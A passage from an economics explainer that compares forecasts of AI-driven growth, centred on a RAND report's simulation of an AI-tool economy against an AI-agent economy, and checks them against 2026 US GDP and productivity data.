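Tobias Sytsma's RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025) compares two imaginary economies between 2025 and 2045. In one, AI only assists people. In the other, AI agents can do any job by themselves, including research, and firms can create more of them by buying computing power. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different assumptions.

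| | Average growth a year | Median growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| No further AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| AI as a tool | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| AI as an independent agent | 5.8% | 4.6% |

Agents therefore add an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth, and 2.6 points in the median comparison. By 2045, the agent economy is on average 3.6 times as large as the tool economy, but a few extreme runs account for much of that gap. The median advantage of 2.6 points would make an economy only about 1.7 times as large after 20 years. In about 2% of the runs, the agent economy ends up slightly smaller than the tool economy.

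The model's assumptions favour agents. It assumes that each agent can fully replace a person and is one to ten times as productive at ordinary work. Firms adopt agents without disruption or political resistance, and the agents are safe. Computing gets 15% cheaper every year until its price has fallen by 99%. The model has no explicit limit on energy, although Sytsma cites a forecast that AI data centres could need 327 gigawatts by 2030. The tool economy is limited by its human population, so it is unsurprising that the agent economy outperforms it.

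Sytsma's production formula is almost the same as Cunningham's, and both treat AI and human workers as interchangeable. They get such different growth rates largely because their numbers of AI workers differ. Cunningham starts with 100 million and doubles them every year. In Sytsma's runs, the number of agents ranges from less than a tenth of the human workforce to thousands of times as many. The computing power each agent needs affects the results more than any other uncertain assumption, and Sytsma calls its range highly speculative.

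The biggest gains come when agents make up at least 90% of researchers, while a share of 10% to 50% brings only marginal gains. This is largely because a 50% share only doubles the number of researchers that people alone could supply, while a 99% share multiplies it by a hundred.

### Can US statistics settle it yet?

The models describe very different economies:

| Forecast | Main assumption | Growth a year |
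|---|---|---|
| Cunningham | The AI workforce doubles every year and can do everything | Approaches 100% |
| Binder | Machines do all the work in the economy | About 100% |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, factory example | Automated factories copy themselves in two years | 32%, for factories |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | All machines improve like computers | Nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Sytsma | Agents can replace people, but their number varies | 4.6% (median) |
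| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | Automation continues as in the past | 2.5% by 2075 |

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November. This is only weak evidence for the faster forecasts, because the figure is about 1.1% growth over three months, scaled up to a year, and quarterly figures vary a lot. The AI boom also raises GDP (the value of everything the economy produces) before AI has made anyone more productive. When a company builds a data centre, the construction counts as output straight away, even if the AI agents that run there never do useful work.

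Productivity is a better test. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That is close to its average since the 1940s and at the low end of its range over the past two years. It is also half the 4.2% growth rate at which Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario begins, although their figure is for income per person. So far, the whole economy isn't improving like the computer industry.

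AI could still have had an effect. If, over four years, it came to save a tenth of the time spent on work that makes up a fifth of all hours, output per hour would rise by about 2% in total, or half a percentage point a year. Productivity growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next for other reasons, so the gain could easily go unnoticed.

The figures don't test the models that assume AGI, because Cunningham, Restrepo and Binder describe what would happen once machines could do all essential work, and in 2026 they can't. A few more years of ordinary growth also couldn't rule out explosive growth later. In Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, the first 75 years look the same whether or not machines eventually do everything.

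GDP can also understate a physical expansion. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American farming became enormously more productive, but demand for food grew much less, and agriculture now accounts for less than 1% of US GDP. If robots made most manufactured goods almost free, those goods would also shrink as a share of GDP, while services that still needed people would take up a larger share. An industrial explosion would then show up sooner in counts of robots, factories and electricity than in GDP growth.

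A change as large as the one in Sytsma's median run would eventually be visible. If output per hour grew by 4.6% a year instead of 2%, it would be about 13% above the old trend after five years. Economists would then need to check whether the industries using the most AI had gained the most, since a recovery from a recession or a surge in investment can also raise productivity for a few years.
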